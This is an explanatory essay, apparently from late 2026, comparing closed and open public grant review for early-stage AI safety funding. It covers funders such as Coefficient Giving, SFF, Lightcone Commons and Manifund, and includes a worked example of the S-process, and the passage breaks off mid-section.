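# Open Public Grant Review versus Closed Review for Funding Early-Stage AI Safety Work

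## How early-stage AI safety work is funded, and what can be open or closed

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. AI companies pay for some of this work, and philanthropy pays for much of the rest. Applicants ask a foundation, a fund or a rich individual for a grant, and the funder decides whether to pay. The sums were small until recently. Donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), plans to spend about $1 billion on catastrophic risks.

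Early-stage safety work means projects by individuals or new organisations with little or no track record, who usually ask for between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars. MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety research, was a side project of some students around Stanford in 2019, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, and its organisers report that over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) cites MATS as evidence that small speculative grants are worth making. Hazell was a grantmaker for two and a half years at Coefficient, as Open Philanthropy is now called, and is quoting its chief executive. The funder therefore chose this example after it had succeeded,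 and we don't learn how many side projects looked equally promising in 2019 and failed.

### Why these projects are hard to judge

A funder has little evidence for judging the next such side project. An established group can show papers and past grants, but a newcomer has only an application form. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking*, points out that applicants must use that form to diagnose what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and prove that they are the right people to run it. To judge whether an applicant is the right person, funders rely on references from people who have worked with them, and an outsider may have no references whom the funder knows.

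Results come slowly, and there is no agreed way to measure them. Coefficient says each dollar of its global health grants should do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, but it does not use that number for AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers there mostly rely on personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and how similar grants turned out. They save calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will come to a conference or whether a bill will get through Congress.

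A bad grant can also do harm beyond wasting money. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret funding advocacy that set off a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising approach. Funders therefore cannot approve every cheap, plausible proposal. But rejecting a proposal, or approving it late, can prevent useful work. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient describes a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other offers. She thinks the grant probably would never have happened if they had waited longer for an answer.

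### The separate choices

A funder can decide separately which parts of its grant process to make open, and many processes are open in some parts and closed in others.

A funder first decides whether to accept applications from people it hasn't invited. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, find most of their grantees themselves, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund keeps up to date. The Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests, but in autumn 2026 it ran an open call with Macroscopic, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), worth around $10 million.

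If a funder receives applications, it can show them only to a few staff members or post them online for anyone to read. It can decide separately who sees the reviews. It could post every proposal but keep its reviewers' opinions private, or let reviewers read one another's scores while showing the public nothing. It can also invite comments only from chosen experts, or accept them from anyone.

If a proposal is published before the funding decision, an outsider who knows that another team has already done the work can say so before the money is committed. Disclosure after the decision still lets outsiders check a funder's record, but funders differ in which parts they disclose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, published the recipients and amounts of its 2026 main round but withheld the names of two of the twelve evaluators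 who privately assessed projects for it. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform with a similar method, had named fifteen evaluators but no grantees as of 1 November 2026.

Funders also differ in who decides. At Coefficient, a staff member investigates a proposal and writes a recommendation, and senior colleagues approve it. Other funders use a panel of reviewers who score the same proposals and reach a joint decision or ranking. On Manifund, each donor decides individually.

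Rejections are the least public part of the process. Kristoffersson, writing from the applicants' side in *David Kristoffersson's quick takes*, accepts that funders cannot give everyone individual feedback and asks them to publish statistics instead. Some already do. The organisers of grantmaking.ai, a $1 million public round, reported 33 awards from 581 applications. A rejected applicant can learn the odds from these figures, but not what was wrong with the proposal.

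Closed review and open public review are two combinations of these choices. In closed review, only the funder and its chosen reviewers see the applications, the reviewers' opinions and the reasons for rejection. In open public review, the funder publishes applications before deciding, lets anyone comment on them, and then publishes its decision and reasons.

Other arrangements change who decides or when the money is paid, and a funder can run them in public or in private. In regranting, a donor gives an individual expert, called a regrantor, a budget to grant at their own discretion. In retroactive funding, a funder pays for work after its results are known. Early backers of a project can hold impact certificates, which are tradable shares in its future credit that a retroactive funder may buy if the project succeeds.

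### The funders in late 2026

The table compares the main funders on these choices. The sums are Manifund's, as of 1 November 2026, and many are estimates. "Not stated" means that Manifund's bulletin does not cover the point.

| Funder | Given in 2025; expected in 2026 | Way in | Who sees applications and reviews before the decision | Who decides | What the public learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
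| Coefficient Giving | $409m; $1bn | Calls for proposals; mostly the staff's own search | Staff and experts they consult | Senior staff, on a grantmaker's recommendation | Grants database, incomplete; rejections not stated |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0; $250m | None for AI safety | Not stated | Not stated | No list of AI resilience grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m; $200m | Occasional calls; mostly the staff's own search | Not stated | Mostly the donors it advises | Number of grantees for one fund; rejections not stated |
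| SFF | $35m; $64m | Open application | Evaluators; others not stated | Funders, on evaluators' recommendations | Recipients and amounts; rejections not stated |
| Lightcone Commons | $0; $45m | Open application | Evaluators; others not stated | Funders, on evaluators' recommendations | Evaluators' names; no first-round results yet |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0; $11m | Open application | Not stated | Not stated | Running totals and a partial list of grantees; rejections not stated |
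| Manifund | $6m; $8m | Public proposal | Everyone | Individual donors and regrantors | Everything on the platform, including unfunded proposals |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m (as the Long-Term Future Fund); $4m | Open application | Not stated | Not stated | No grants under the new name yet |

Coefficient's $409 million covers two of its funds, one of which is for global catastrophic risks in general, and its $1 billion for 2026 is also for catastrophic risks as a whole, not only AI. But its public database omits some very large AI grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. Coefficient puts its 2025 funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million.

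Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to roughly $1.85 billion, including five funders left out of the table and some money counted twice because funders also give through one another. Manifund's own $8 million is less than 0.5% of that, down from about 1% in 2025, so public review's share has fallen even though its dollar amount has grown. The six funders that take general applications at any time, public or private, account for about 8% of the expected total. Most of the money is out of reach for applicants the funders don't already know, unless a funder has issued a call that fits their idea.

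Coefficient and Manifund are much closer in number of grants than in dollars. Coefficient's 232 grants in 2025 averaged nearly $1.8 million, whereas the 144 projects that received money through Manifund averaged about $41,000, so Manifund is an ordinary place to ask for $40,000. BlueDot, a training organisation that gave away almost nothing before 2026, had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, most of them for a few thousand dollars.

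Early-stage funding also moved to different organisations in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million. In September, Coefficient handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot. Coefficient also opened *Project Tailwind* (2026) that month, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. Its grants start at $200,000, near the top of the early-stage range.

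The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest to classify. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* set out its programme on AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. In June 2026 the Foundation's staff were finalising more than $130 million in grants under that programme, to be made public soon. By 1 November the Foundation had published neither a list of these grants nor an application route for AI safety work, and the latest announcements on its news page a few days later included neither. It does not withhold such lists as a rule, since on 1 October *Supporting Communities* (2026) had named all 163 nonprofits that share $50 million from its fund for community groups.

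### More money than people to give it away

Far more money for AI safety may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the closing price of 23 November. That figure combines a company fund holding 5% of the shares, the stock that employees have pledged, and the company's match of up to three shares for each one pledged. It excludes the seven founders' promise, revocable and not legally binding, to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. None of this money is earmarked for AI safety. But 80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, so even 1% of the $144 billion would be more than a quarter of that total.

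The charitable windfall expected from Anthropic's IPO will not arrive all at once. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The windfall may also shrink. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's older donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

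Skilled grantmakers are already scarce. In March 2026, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants, a low-confidence figure that took him twenty minutes to produce. Manifund's broader count, which includes operations and communications staff, is about 140 people across its thirteen main funders, or about $13 million of expected giving per person. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly met the funding bar get rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, most of which would otherwise go unspent for another year.

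Hazell and Muehlhauser both wanted readers to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours, which makes the same case, gets most of its money from Coefficient. Still, their account is easier to believe because turning away good projects for lack of staff reflects poorly on a funder. It is less clear how many good projects were waiting. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, agreed that having too few grantmakers had limited its giving, but added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. If that is still true, finding people who have not applied will help more than reading applications faster.

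The alternatives to staff review are partly ways around this shortage. Public comments rely on volunteers, regranting relies on experts who have other jobs, and retroactive funding delays judgment until there is work to assess. Whether any of them is better than a small professional staff depends on how well each process finds promising unknown people, avoids herding and resists capture. Promising unknown people are applicants whose work would turn out well but whom nobody in the funder's circle can vouch for. Herding happens when reviewers move towards opinions they have already seen, so that many opinions carry little more information than the first few. A process is captured when it comes to serve a narrow group, such as its donors, insiders, AI companies or organised applicants.

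## The case for closed review

People who run closed review seldom set out to defend it. They mention their reasons in passing, when they recruit a colleague, launch a platform or explain a batch of grants, and the case is stronger than these scattered remarks suggest.

Much of the case for closed review starts from applicants' incentives. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, and by his own count has helped give away more than $150 million. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, observes that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. Evaluators therefore have to rely on references, who can supply what the applicant left out. A former supervisor may say on the phone that someone has good ideas but never finishes anything. Few supervisors would post that under their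 own name about someone they will meet at the next conference, though journals have tested how much reviewers soften their criticism when they have to sign it.

A funder's words also carry more weight than other people's. Hazell found at Coefficient that people behaved differently around him because he could direct money, and that a badly worded email from a grantmaker could be taken more seriously than its writer intended. If a grantmaker posted a badly worded comment on a public page, other funders would read it too.

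Rejected applicants have the most to lose from publicity. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants programme that covers many causes, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 awards from 654 applications. It also gives the other 612, as a group, reasons for their rejection. The evaluators could not study some ideas deeply enough to feel comfortable, had complicated conflicts of interest over others, and ran out of money. The post adds that a few applicants were suffering from "LLM psychosis", meaning delusions bound up with their use of chatbots. It could be that blunt because it named none of them. If the applications had been public, readers would have tried to work out which applicants it meant.

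Some projects also need to be kept secret. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. He admits that he is asking readers to trust him, and suggests that anyone considering a career in grantmaking ask grantmakers privately for more evidence. That may be reasonable, but it means that part of the evidence for closed review is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the hidden successes outnumber the hidden failures.

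Donors also want privacy. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects newly rich donors to worry that they will lose the ability to have normal friendships and conversations once they start looking for projects to fund. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, has a milder form of the same worry himself. A donor who can read applications without announcing it may start giving sooner.

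### One application at Coefficient Giving

Around the end of 2024, the researcher Jason Gross asked Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient, for $10,000 for computing time on an experiment. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel 2025) describes what came of the request, and Hazell describes the usual stages.

A grantmaker starts by reading the proposal and investigating it. Mendel does the technical part of this mostly by talking to leading researchers, though he also reads some papers. On a large grant, he often works with a generalist colleague, who checks things like whether the organisation has a healthy board while he thinks about the research.

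The grantmaker can then change the proposal. Hazell's options are to ask for a budget that expands one part of the work and shrinks another, lengthen or shorten the grant, make the second half of the money depend on milestones, suggest a hire the applicant hadn't considered, or push for something more ambitious. Mendel did the last of these, and after several conversations he gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to try to found something in formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified.

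The grantmaker then writes a recommendation to senior colleagues, a step that Hazell thinks people underrate. A proposal can look obviously good to someone who has spent months on a subfield but not to a chief executive with many other responsibilities, so the grantmaker has to argue for it inside the organisation. Afterwards, the grantmaker stays in touch with grantees, advising them on strategy, making introductions and suggesting people they might hire. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on work other than making grants.

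Gross and Agrawal founded Theorem, which became the first formal verification startup accepted by the accelerator Y Combinator and raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. They told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Mendel was recruiting when he told this story and presumably chose a favorable example, and a high valuation is better evidence of commercial promise than of safety. But the grant was a hundred times the size of the request, and a process that only votes on proposals as written would have given Gross either $10,000 or nothing.

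Mendel generalises from cases like this that "grantmakers don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them." He spends most of his time soliciting better proposals, by writing calls for the research Coefficient wants or by pitching research agendas to promising people. Over the year before he wrote, his team tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants, and it believes that the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the extra staff found more excellent grants as well as more marginal ones. The team was assessing its own work, but a colleague who commented on the post explained how an additional grantmaker could improve the grants. The colleague thought that without Mendel, Coefficient would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because nobody else on the team knew those areas as well.

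The stage before an applicant has a plan needs privacy. Catherine Brewer's two researchers, who were leaving an AI company, could hardly have posted a public proposal while they were still making up their minds. Once there is a plan, a funder could help the applicant improve it in private and then post it for comment before paying.

Elicitation also competes for staff time with reading applications from strangers. Coefficient paused its call for AI governance proposals in early 2026, partly because it wanted staff to spend more time seeking out grants. Limited staff time also restricts how closely anyone can examine each grant. Mendel's team expected to give more than $140 million in 2025 with three grant investigators, or roughly $47 million each.

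### The Long-Term Future Fund's published reasons

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) kept its review private but for some years published long explanations of its grants. Its *April 2019* (2019) is the best-known example. The fund's members voted independently, talked until they reached a consensus, and recommended $923,150 for 23 grantees. When time allowed, the member most excited about each grant wrote up the reasons for it. Some write-ups were a few lines long, while those by Habryka, then a member, were the length of essays.

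One of Habryka's essays defended $28,000 for giving copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning, to contestants at two mathematics olympiads. He separately assessed how the book affects readers, whether olympiad contestants are a good audience, and whether the team could carry out the plan. He considered the team the weakest part of the case because he didn't know the applicant and had received no strong endorsement. Another essay backed $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who had taught himself the field's background in public on LessWrong. Habryka admired how Turner worked but thought his research direction was very unlikely to achieve much. He said he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant if researchers he trusted hadn't told him they were excited about it.

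So a funder can criticise its own grantee in print, under the grantmaker's name. Habryka also noted that some grants had arguments that were easier to defend in public than the ones that had persuaded him, and that he had tried to give his real reasons. A less stubborn grantmaker would have given the more defensible ones, which is a fair reason to doubt that compulsory publication would produce write-ups like his. He was also writing about applicants who received funding, and nobody wrote essays about those who didn't.

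The write-ups also exposed the fund's personal ties. Another member, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan's independent research and mentioned that the two had founded a software company together. One reason he gave was that he learned a lot about AI safety every time they talked. Turner's grant was the same size, and without the write-ups a reader of the grants list could not have told that it rested on a body of public work while Srinivasan's rested largely on acquaintance.

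Habryka answered readers' questions on the EA Forum, where the effective altruism movement discusses its projects. He also amended the book essay to explain that the olympiads' organisers would give the books as prizes to all 650 people who had qualified to take part. The fund eventually paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, $48,000 less than recommended. The book grant was almost certainly dropped, because the only pairs of grants on the list that add up to $48,000 combine it with one of two $20,000 grants. The totals don't show whether criticism played a part, since every recommendation still had to pass checks by the charity that housed the fund.

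Later write-ups were shorter, and some came long after the decision. In February 2022 the LTFF gave $200,000 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money. The fund manager who investigated the grant later wrote that he had felt shaky about it at the time but now felt really good about it. One of the founders, Austin Chen, went on to found Manifund, which runs the field's main public grant process. The LTFF also published lists of fictionalised applications, close to real ones that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors its standard for funding without identifying anyone.

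The last narrative report covers grants up to March 2024. The essays probably shrank and then stopped because the fund's members lacked time. They had already blamed lack of time for the essays' uneven lengths in 2019, when they had 23 grants to explain, and the fund later made several times as many a year. But the reports did not return in 2025, when the fund made fewer grants all year than in that single 2019 round. This suggests that reporting that depends on busy people's goodwill lapses easily and is hard to restart.

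According to Manifund, the LTFF's outgoing managers said it closed in August 2026 partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Several planned to keep making grants part-time elsewhere. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. The new fund has promised a quarterly report before the end of 2026.

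### How the S-process divides money

Most panels average their members' opinions or talk until they agree, and unusual projects tend to lose out either way. The S-process, which SFF developed with Habryka's team and others, is meant to keep the opinions separate until the money is allocated.

Each evaluator draws a curve for each project they assess, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Curves usually fall, because a project's first $50,000 pays for its best ideas. The evaluators meet to discuss their differences and can redraw their curves until the last meeting ends. They choose topics by approval voting, in which everyone votes for as many topics as they like. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much they value the next dollar spent on each one's advice. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a simulation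 turns these curves into grants, and funders may make some final adjustments.

In the simulation, evaluators take turns funding projects. The function v(i, j, x) is the value evaluator i puts on the next dollar to project j when the project already has x dollars from all sources. On each turn, evaluator i gives a small amount to the project with the highest v(i, j, x). This raises x for that project and changes every evaluator's value for its next dollar. Another evaluator then takes a turn, and the simulation stops when the budgets run out.

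Suppose a funder has $200,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $100,000. Three projects each want $100,000. To keep the arithmetic short, Ana and Ben allocate money in $50,000 slices, and the numbers are the value per dollar of a project's first and second slices.

| | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's values (first slice, second slice) | 6, 4 | 5, 3 | 10, 7 |
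| Ben's values (first slice, second slice) | 8, 6 | 7, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Average of the four values | 6 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Grant from a panel that ranks by average | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Grant from the S-process | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

A panel that ranks projects by average score would fund X and Y and have nothing left for Z, which Ben thinks is worthless. In the S-process, Ana goes first and gives a slice of funding to Z, which she values at 10. Ben gives a slice to X, which he values at 8. Ana then compares a second slice for Z (7) with a first for Y (5) or a second for X (4), and gives to Z again. Ben compares a first slice for Y (7) with a second for X (6) and gives to Y. Z ends up with the largest grant despite having the lowest average score.

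Ana's influence depends on how much money the funder lets her allocate. If the funder had trusted Ben with $150,000 and Ana with $50,000, Z would have received $50,000, X the full $100,000 and Y $50,000. But as long as Ana has money and puts Z first, Ben can't reduce Z's funding to zero, however little he thinks of it. For odd projects by unknown people, this is the most attractive feature of the S-process, because they need to persuade only one evaluator to get some funding.

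The drawback is that Ben's zero doesn't reduce what Ana gives Z, whether he meant that Z is useless or that it would set off a backlash and hurt other people's work. An average would at least have counted his objection. SFF's 2026 round brought a dispute over who should be able to stop a grant. SFF also attributed $10.4 million of that round, about a sixth of the total, to what it calls a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". If this is an artificial evaluator with everyone's average opinions, as the name suggests, then SFF allocated part of the money by the averaging that the S-process otherwise avoids.

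Evaluators could also cheat slightly. If Ana loved X and expected Ben to fund it, she could understate her enthusiasm and save her budget for Z. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system somewhat, but says they can't do it without being obvious, and that SFF has been unusually good at shutting out those who try. This defence relies on evaluators reading one another's curves and all being willing to object to gaming.

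The process also now has more applications than its evaluators can review carefully. Mowshowitz faced more than 200 in the 2026 round, even after an earlier filter had removed those without an initial endorsement. SFF nominally asks evaluators for 30 hours, which allows at most nine minutes per application and no time for meetings. He put in more than 30 hours and knew many of the applicants from earlier rounds, but still felt he had far too little time. He thinks well of the S-process overall, so his verdict that it was "clearly breaking down" under the load carries some weight. Depth is one of the main things closed review is supposed to offer, and in this round even an experienced evaluator couldn't review every application in depth.

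### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to open the S-process to more donors and relieve some of that strain. Evaluators no longer have to look at every application, attend meetings or talk to each other. They submit a funding order, stating where they would put each successive dollar if they were the only funder. Donors also submit funding orders, which can include evaluators as well as projects. A donor might follow one evaluator until that evaluator's next recommendation looks no better than a second evaluator's, then follow both, and also fund a favourite project directly.

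When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. At launch, Jaan Tallinn had tentatively offered $10 million and Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is Coefficient's main funder, about $5 million. If both wanted to fund a $300,000 project in full, Tallinn would pay $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. If Tallinn thought the project deserved only $150,000, he would pay $100,000 of that amount and Moskovitz $50,000, and Moskovitz would also pay the remaining $150,000.

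The rule addresses a problem among private donors. Unlike an investor, who wants to get into a good company early, when shares are cheap, a donor would rather give last, because if somebody else funds a project they both like, the donor can keep the money for things that nobody else will fund. Lightcone Commons says its rule is "not a perfect algorithm" but good enough and very flexible. Donors can see most evaluations and simulate where their money would go before committing any. Once they lock in their choices, they have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds.

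The public sees none of this, but by default every evaluator and donor on the platform can see everyone's funding order. Evaluators can keep their longer assessments to themselves or share them with named people, all funders and evaluators, or everyone on the platform except applicants. Habryka encourages them to share widely, partly because donors will trust them more and partly because other evaluators will then argue with them. Evaluators may also start to copy one another, and privacy from the public does not prevent this herding.

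Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* sets the terms for applicants. Funders, evaluators and people with budgets for immediate grants can all read an application, and any of them may show it to outside referees or reveal publicly that the person applied. Rejected applicants therefore get less protection than "closed" suggests, though applicants with highly sensitive information can leave it out and ask evaluators to get in touch. After the round, donors decide whether to disclose their grants and evaluators may publish their funding orders, so the public sees only what participants choose to release.

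The first round closed to applications on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due two months later. Habryka had expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million, but the platform later reported a total of about $45 million. On 1 November, Manifold Markets, which received an LTFF grant in 2022, announced that the round's funders had decided to give it $275,000. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided and published a report on what the round funded. It will take much longer to learn whether the grants were good. The $45 million total, which is more than SFF distributed in all of 2025, does show that donors will use such a platform.

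### How slow is it?

Slowness is the easiest complaint about closed review to check. One reader of Habryka's launch post worked out that applicants could wait between two and five months, depending on when they applied, and called that unfortunate. Lightcone Commons says the average charitable grant application takes more than six months. Manifund collected the times below, mostly from funders' own statements. BlueDot, which decides on its grants in-house, is at the top.

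| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Generally $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First response within 21 days (target) |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |
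| Lightcone Commons, first round | Not published by 1 November | About 2 months after the deadline (planned) |
| Coefficient's capacity-building call | Not stated | Within 3 months |
| SFF, 2026 main round | About $550,000 on average | About 5 months from deadline to published results |

Closed review can be fast. BlueDot's Rapid Grants take about fifteen minutes to apply for and five days to decide. That is about as fast as anything on Manifund, where the Falcon Fund, which works through public proposals, aims to decide in a week. BlueDot has made more than a thousand grants, averaging about $7,200, so it serves more than a small circle of applicants.

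Funders are slow mostly because they make large grants and decide in rounds. SFF's evaluators compare hundreds of projects, and no applicant gets an answer until they finish, unless one of SFF's individual grantors pays something in advance. Habryka wants to move Lightcone Commons to monthly rounds in early 2027 and expects that to cut the average wait to two or three weeks. A funder could make smaller grants or hold more frequent rounds whether its applications are public or private.

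But BlueDot's speed weakens a different part of the case for closed review, because nobody can take many references or rethink a project's strategy in five days for a $7,200 grant. Jason Gross's original request for $10,000 would have fitted a Rapid Grant. He might have had his computing time within a week, but he would not have had the series of conversations about founding something larger. Defenders of closed review can point to one funder that is quick and another that reviews projects in depth, but so far the two make different kinds of grant.

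### What applicants and outsiders pay for it

Private funding makes both applicants and funders repeat work. Lightcone Commons complains that an applicant may have to approach dozens of funders and rephrase the same project for each. The funders then repeat one another's investigations because they can't see the others' notes. Some of them even share a donor. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient, paid for nearly half of SFF's 2026 main round and joined the first round of Lightcone Commons. Sharing applications privately helps. Lightcone Commons imported live applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and its evaluators can read each other's assessments if the writers allow it. This addresses duplication within the platform but doesn't help anyone outside it.

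Hiding the reasons for refusals does more damage. Some projects are refused only because the grantmaker is short of staff, and Hazell adds that a donor's firm preferences sometimes rule out work that the grantmaker thinks is good. Applicants who get no explanation can't tell either of these from a judgment that the project is bad, and may give up on something worth doing. Funders could fix much of this by telling each applicant in a sentence which of the three reasons applied, while keeping the rest of the review closed.

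When review is closed, outsiders can't see a funder's mistakes and so can't correct them. A critic who had three calls with Coefficient argued, in a comment on Mendel's post, that Coefficient rarely funds the work favoured by people with strong technical ideas about the hard parts of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), because few of its grantmakers have such ideas themselves. The critic partly blamed institutional inertia, but thought it mattered more that nearly everyone who talks to grantmakers wants money for something specific, so grantmakers rarely hear a disinterested account of the field. This criticism is hard to assess from outside, which illustrates the problem. It also shows that privacy makes referees more candid but not applicants, who flatter a funder as readily in private as in public.

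Closed review also depends on networks. Mendel says it helps a grantmaker to be well connected, and a private process has few other ways to learn about someone without a track record. The circle of judges is also small. Lundin of the Transformative AI Fund and Caleb Parikh, who headed the LTFF, are evaluators on Lightcone Commons, where people become evaluators only if Habryka selects them or a donor brings them in. Someone who made a poor impression on one of them may meet the same opinion at the next funder. Still, these processes don't formally require applicants to know a grantmaker, and in its 2019 round the LTFF recommended funding a student it had noticed through his public posts and a stranger with no strong endorsement.

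The last objection is that closed funders rarely hold their reviewers to written scoring rules. Lightcone Commons doesn't require evaluators to use a rubric. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), someone who judged grants at the LTFF described the usual method as comparing each new proposal with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If a proposal cost three times as much as the breakeven grant, the evaluator asked whether it would do more good than three such grants. That question is sensible and takes less time than a calculation, but the commenter said the comparison was often implicit. Two reviewers with different breakeven grants in mind could therefore treat the same applicant differently without noticing.

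In defence of closed review, Lightcone Commons argues that there are very few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that applicants can't fake, so applicants would soon learn from a published checklist what to write. This supports keeping a rubric private much more strongly than it supports having none, since a funder could have its reviewers score the same handful of applications against a private rubric and compare their scores without showing the rubric to applicants.

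## The case for public applications and public comments

The people who build public funding platforms don't expect to replace private funders. The team behind grantmaking.ai announced its $1 million public round of summer 2026 in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.) The post calls the few large private funds great and still the most effective way to support AI safety. The team wants public review mainly for small grants, which it thinks get the least attention from existing funders.

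The team had made its fuller argument that spring in *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), which describes a hypothetical donor with $500,000 and no contacts. Most projects that need money are discussed in private emails and Slack channels, so outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. Experienced grantmakers have opinions about most of these projects, but they share them in private, where a newcomer never hears them. The team wants a website where this donor can quickly find fifteen projects that still need money and that several people the donor trusts consider excellent.

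### What publication adds

An applicant who posts a proposal publicly writes it once, and any funder can find it. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors and is run by JueYan Zhang, has no application form. Manifund advises people seeking money from the fund to post a public proposal. The fund gave $2.77 million in 28 grants through its Manifund account between January and 1 November 2026, equal to nearly 40% of the $7.05 million that moved through the platform in that time. Zhang may have found some of those projects himself and used Manifund only to pay them, so public proposals led to at most $2.77 million of the fund's grants in that period.

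Lightcone Commons saves applicants much of the same work, and its evaluators can recommend any organisation, including ones that never applied. But the platform asks prospective funders to book an onboarding call and to see a real chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round. Anyone can read a public proposal, including a donor with $5,000. Donors who want privacy, such as a newly rich one who hasn't told anybody about their plans, can also read it without revealing that they have money to give.

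Publishing applications also lets people correct a funder before it pays. Public comments work well for technical objections, though they can't replace a confidential reference. Someone who has already tried the proposed experiment can explain why it failed, and the applicant can reply publicly, so the next funder can read both. Future applicants can learn from the exchange too. Some will learn only which phrases reviewers like, but a detailed reason for funding a particular project is harder to copy than a checklist.

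Public comments could also help with the shortage of grantmakers. The grantmaking.ai team hopes that people who consistently write careful reviews on its site will build a visible record and eventually receive a budget. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* already provides part of such a record for its regrantors, listing 331 grants with the reasoning behind them. However, a list of grants shows only what a person chose to fund. If reviewers also comment on proposals they wouldn't fund, a donor can check three years later how those projects turned out, at least those that found money elsewhere. The comments are dated, so reviewers can't quietly improve their predictions afterwards.

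For applicants without contacts, the main attraction of a public application is that a referee can find them. A researcher who has used an applicant's code but never met them can comment that it works. BlueDot and other private funders also accept applications from strangers, but outsiders can't see those applications, so they can't volunteer to vouch for the applicants.

Finally, the team expects AI agents to take over much of the work of gathering and cleaning information about grants, for example by flagging an organisation that is running out of money or matching projects to a funder's priorities. Any donor's agent could do this with public data, whereas agents can use private data only for the funders who hold it.

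### How a proposal works on Manifund

A commenter under the launch post had a full-time job, volunteered in AI safety, and wanted to switch to safety work if they could raise enough money. A $5,000 grant would have been useless to them, so they asked whether funders could make pledges that counted only if others pledged enough as well.

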